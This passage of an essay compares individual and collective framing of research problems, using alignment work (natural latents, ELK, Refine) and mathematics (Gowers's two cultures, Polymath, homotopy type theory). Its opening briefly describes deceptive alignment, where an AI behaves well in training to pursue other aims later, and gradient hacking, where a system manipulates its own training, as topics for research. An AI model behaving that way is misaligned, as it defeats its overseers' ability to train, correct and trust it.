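Some conceptual researchers invite others to work on their problems. In August 2022 Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, published a list of conceptual projects he hoped others would take on. One was a paper that would use standard machine-learning terms and simple examples to describe deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well in training so that it can pursue other aims later. Another would do the same for "gradient hacking", in which a system manipulates its own training.

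Ngo could describe these projects in a sentence or two because much of the framing already existed. People knew roughly what deceptive alignment meant, and the remaining work was to make it precise enough for a different audience. That is conceptual work that somebody without Ngo's particular view could do. The list is less informative about concerns that nobody has named yet.

adamShimi went further and argued that the field needed many new framings from people working independently. Nobody knew which approach was right, so a variety of approaches would reveal more about the problem, partly through their different mistakes. In 2022 he ran Refine, an incubator for people who might develop unusual approaches of their own. His argument denies that progress depends on one particular person. It still leaves each framing to an individual, however, and it gives people a reason to stay apart for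 a while, because early discussion could make their ideas more alike. The convergence among the ELK entries suggests that staying apart may not be enough.

When researchers converge on the same problem, that can also be evidence that progress doesn't depend on one person's view of it. Wentworth wrote in 2022 that he, Christiano and Garrabrant had "all basically converged" on the problem of how one mind's concepts relate to another's and to the world. If that is right, the problem shaped their direction more than any one person's outlook did, much as Maynard and Tao independently reached similar ideas about prime gaps. But the three shared a concern more than a way of framing it. Christiano's group went on to study estimates for random networks, and Wentworth studied natural latents. One reader could not see how Garrabrant's published work fitted the description, and Wentworth replied that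 Garrabrant had not yet published much on the topic.

A more direct reply to the dependence argument is that a framing nobody else can use is unfinished. Until it is written down, nobody, including its holder, can tell whether it is a deep idea or a confusion. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* presents another researcher's proof of Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem in a different mathematical language. That researcher needed the assumptions and the conclusion, but not how Wentworth came to care about them. An unfinished framing can still be productive, however. Garrabrant spent two years on logical uncertainty before finding a criterion that others could use, and an early demand for one might have committed the research to the wrong problem.

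### Problem-solvers and theory-builders

Gowers's essay "The Two Cultures of Mathematics" draws a related distinction between mathematicians who mainly want to solve problems and those who mainly want to build theories. According to the summary in *The cultures of mathematics education*, his example of a problem-solver is Erdős and of a theory-builder the geometer Michael Atiyah. Combinatorics and graph theory lean towards problems, while geometry and algebraic topology lean towards theory.

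Polymath grew out of the problem-solving culture, while the n-Category Café belongs more to the theory-building one. Gowers had distinguished the Café from his own experiment because it served a whole research programme. In a post on the Café, *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*, Corfield (2007) observed that Tao's blog displayed a different aesthetic from the one largely admired there, and thought Gowers's essay was the best attempt to capture the difference. He added that people should use the two labels carefully.

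In a passage in MacTutor's *Quotations*, Gowers suggests that theory is the less solitary activity. He writes that progress in fields such as algebraic number theory often comes from cleverly combining many existing results, so researchers need to know a great deal about one another's work. Someone who spends years alone on a problem in these fields risks finding that others have lost interest in it. Theory-building there is collective, though it involves a whole discipline working over decades.

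Problem-solvers also rely on knowledge that they do not state as theorems. Gowers argued that the important ideas in combinatorics are often general principles. One is that a random example may be close to the best possible. For example, a method from Erdős shows that 100 people need not include ten who all know one another or ten who are all strangers. A coin toss decides whether each pair know each other. There are about 17.3 trillion groups of ten, and each has a 1 in 17.6 trillion chance of being all acquaintances or all strangers, so the average number of such groups is about 0.98. Since the average is below 1, some arrangement must have no such group.

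Experts learn when to try this by solving problems, not from any single theorem. Polymath1 still succeeded in combinatorics because many of its participants had absorbed the same principles. Collaboration can therefore work when it depends on unwritten knowledge, but it is harder in a young field, where only one or two people may have that knowledge.

Homotopy type theory is probably the closest thing to an openly built theory. It is a proposed foundation for mathematics that connects the study of shapes with the languages used in proof checkers. During a special year at the Institute for Advanced Study in 2012 and 2013, a few dozen mathematicians and computer scientists wrote a textbook of several hundred pages on it in about six months. They kept the text in a public repository and invited corrections. They also worked out together how to write informal proofs in the new system, which was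 partly a matter of framing.

However, Vladimir Voevodsky had already proposed the central axiom, and others had found the link between shapes and types. The collaborators also spent months in the same building. The case shows that a group can develop a theory and decide how people should use it. It is much weaker evidence that strangers could find the theory's first principles in a comment thread.

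### Can individuals frame problems and groups solve them?

A compromise is for individuals to choose the problems and for groups to take over once somebody has stated them. This describes both Polymath1 and the natural-latents bounty fairly well. It would also help if the dependence claim were partly right, since a group would not have to learn the founder's whole outlook.

The stages are hard to separate, though. Neyman's impossibility proof led ARC to change what it wanted from a heuristic estimator, and the failed resampling lemma nearly led Wentworth and Lorell to change what they meant by an error. If solving a problem often shows that it was the wrong one, solvers need a way to reach the person who framed it. The 2025 thread worked because the founders answered within hours and posted their doubts as well as their results. If the founders had already moved to another subject, Harwood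 and Gillen could still have refuted the lemma, but they would have had to decide for themselves whether to repair the theorem or replace its definitions.

AI systems shorten the solving stage, which weakens the complaint that answers come too late. Lorell's proof took about a month, after people had worked on the conjecture for over a year. But Wentworth and Lorell had wanted a proof to give them insight as well as settle whether the conjecture was true. They thought they had found an unexpected structure in the best latents through their failed argument, and planned further work around it. Lorell declined to write the 2026 proof out in prose, describing it as unfit for "even impolite human company", and at first had not studied carefully how it worked. Another researcher who had worked on the problem hoped for a proof with a constant close to the true one, because the proof of a loose bound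 might rely on steps that gave no insight into the problem. Lean could confirm the theorem was true, but the founders still needed a proof they could learn from to help them choose the next question.
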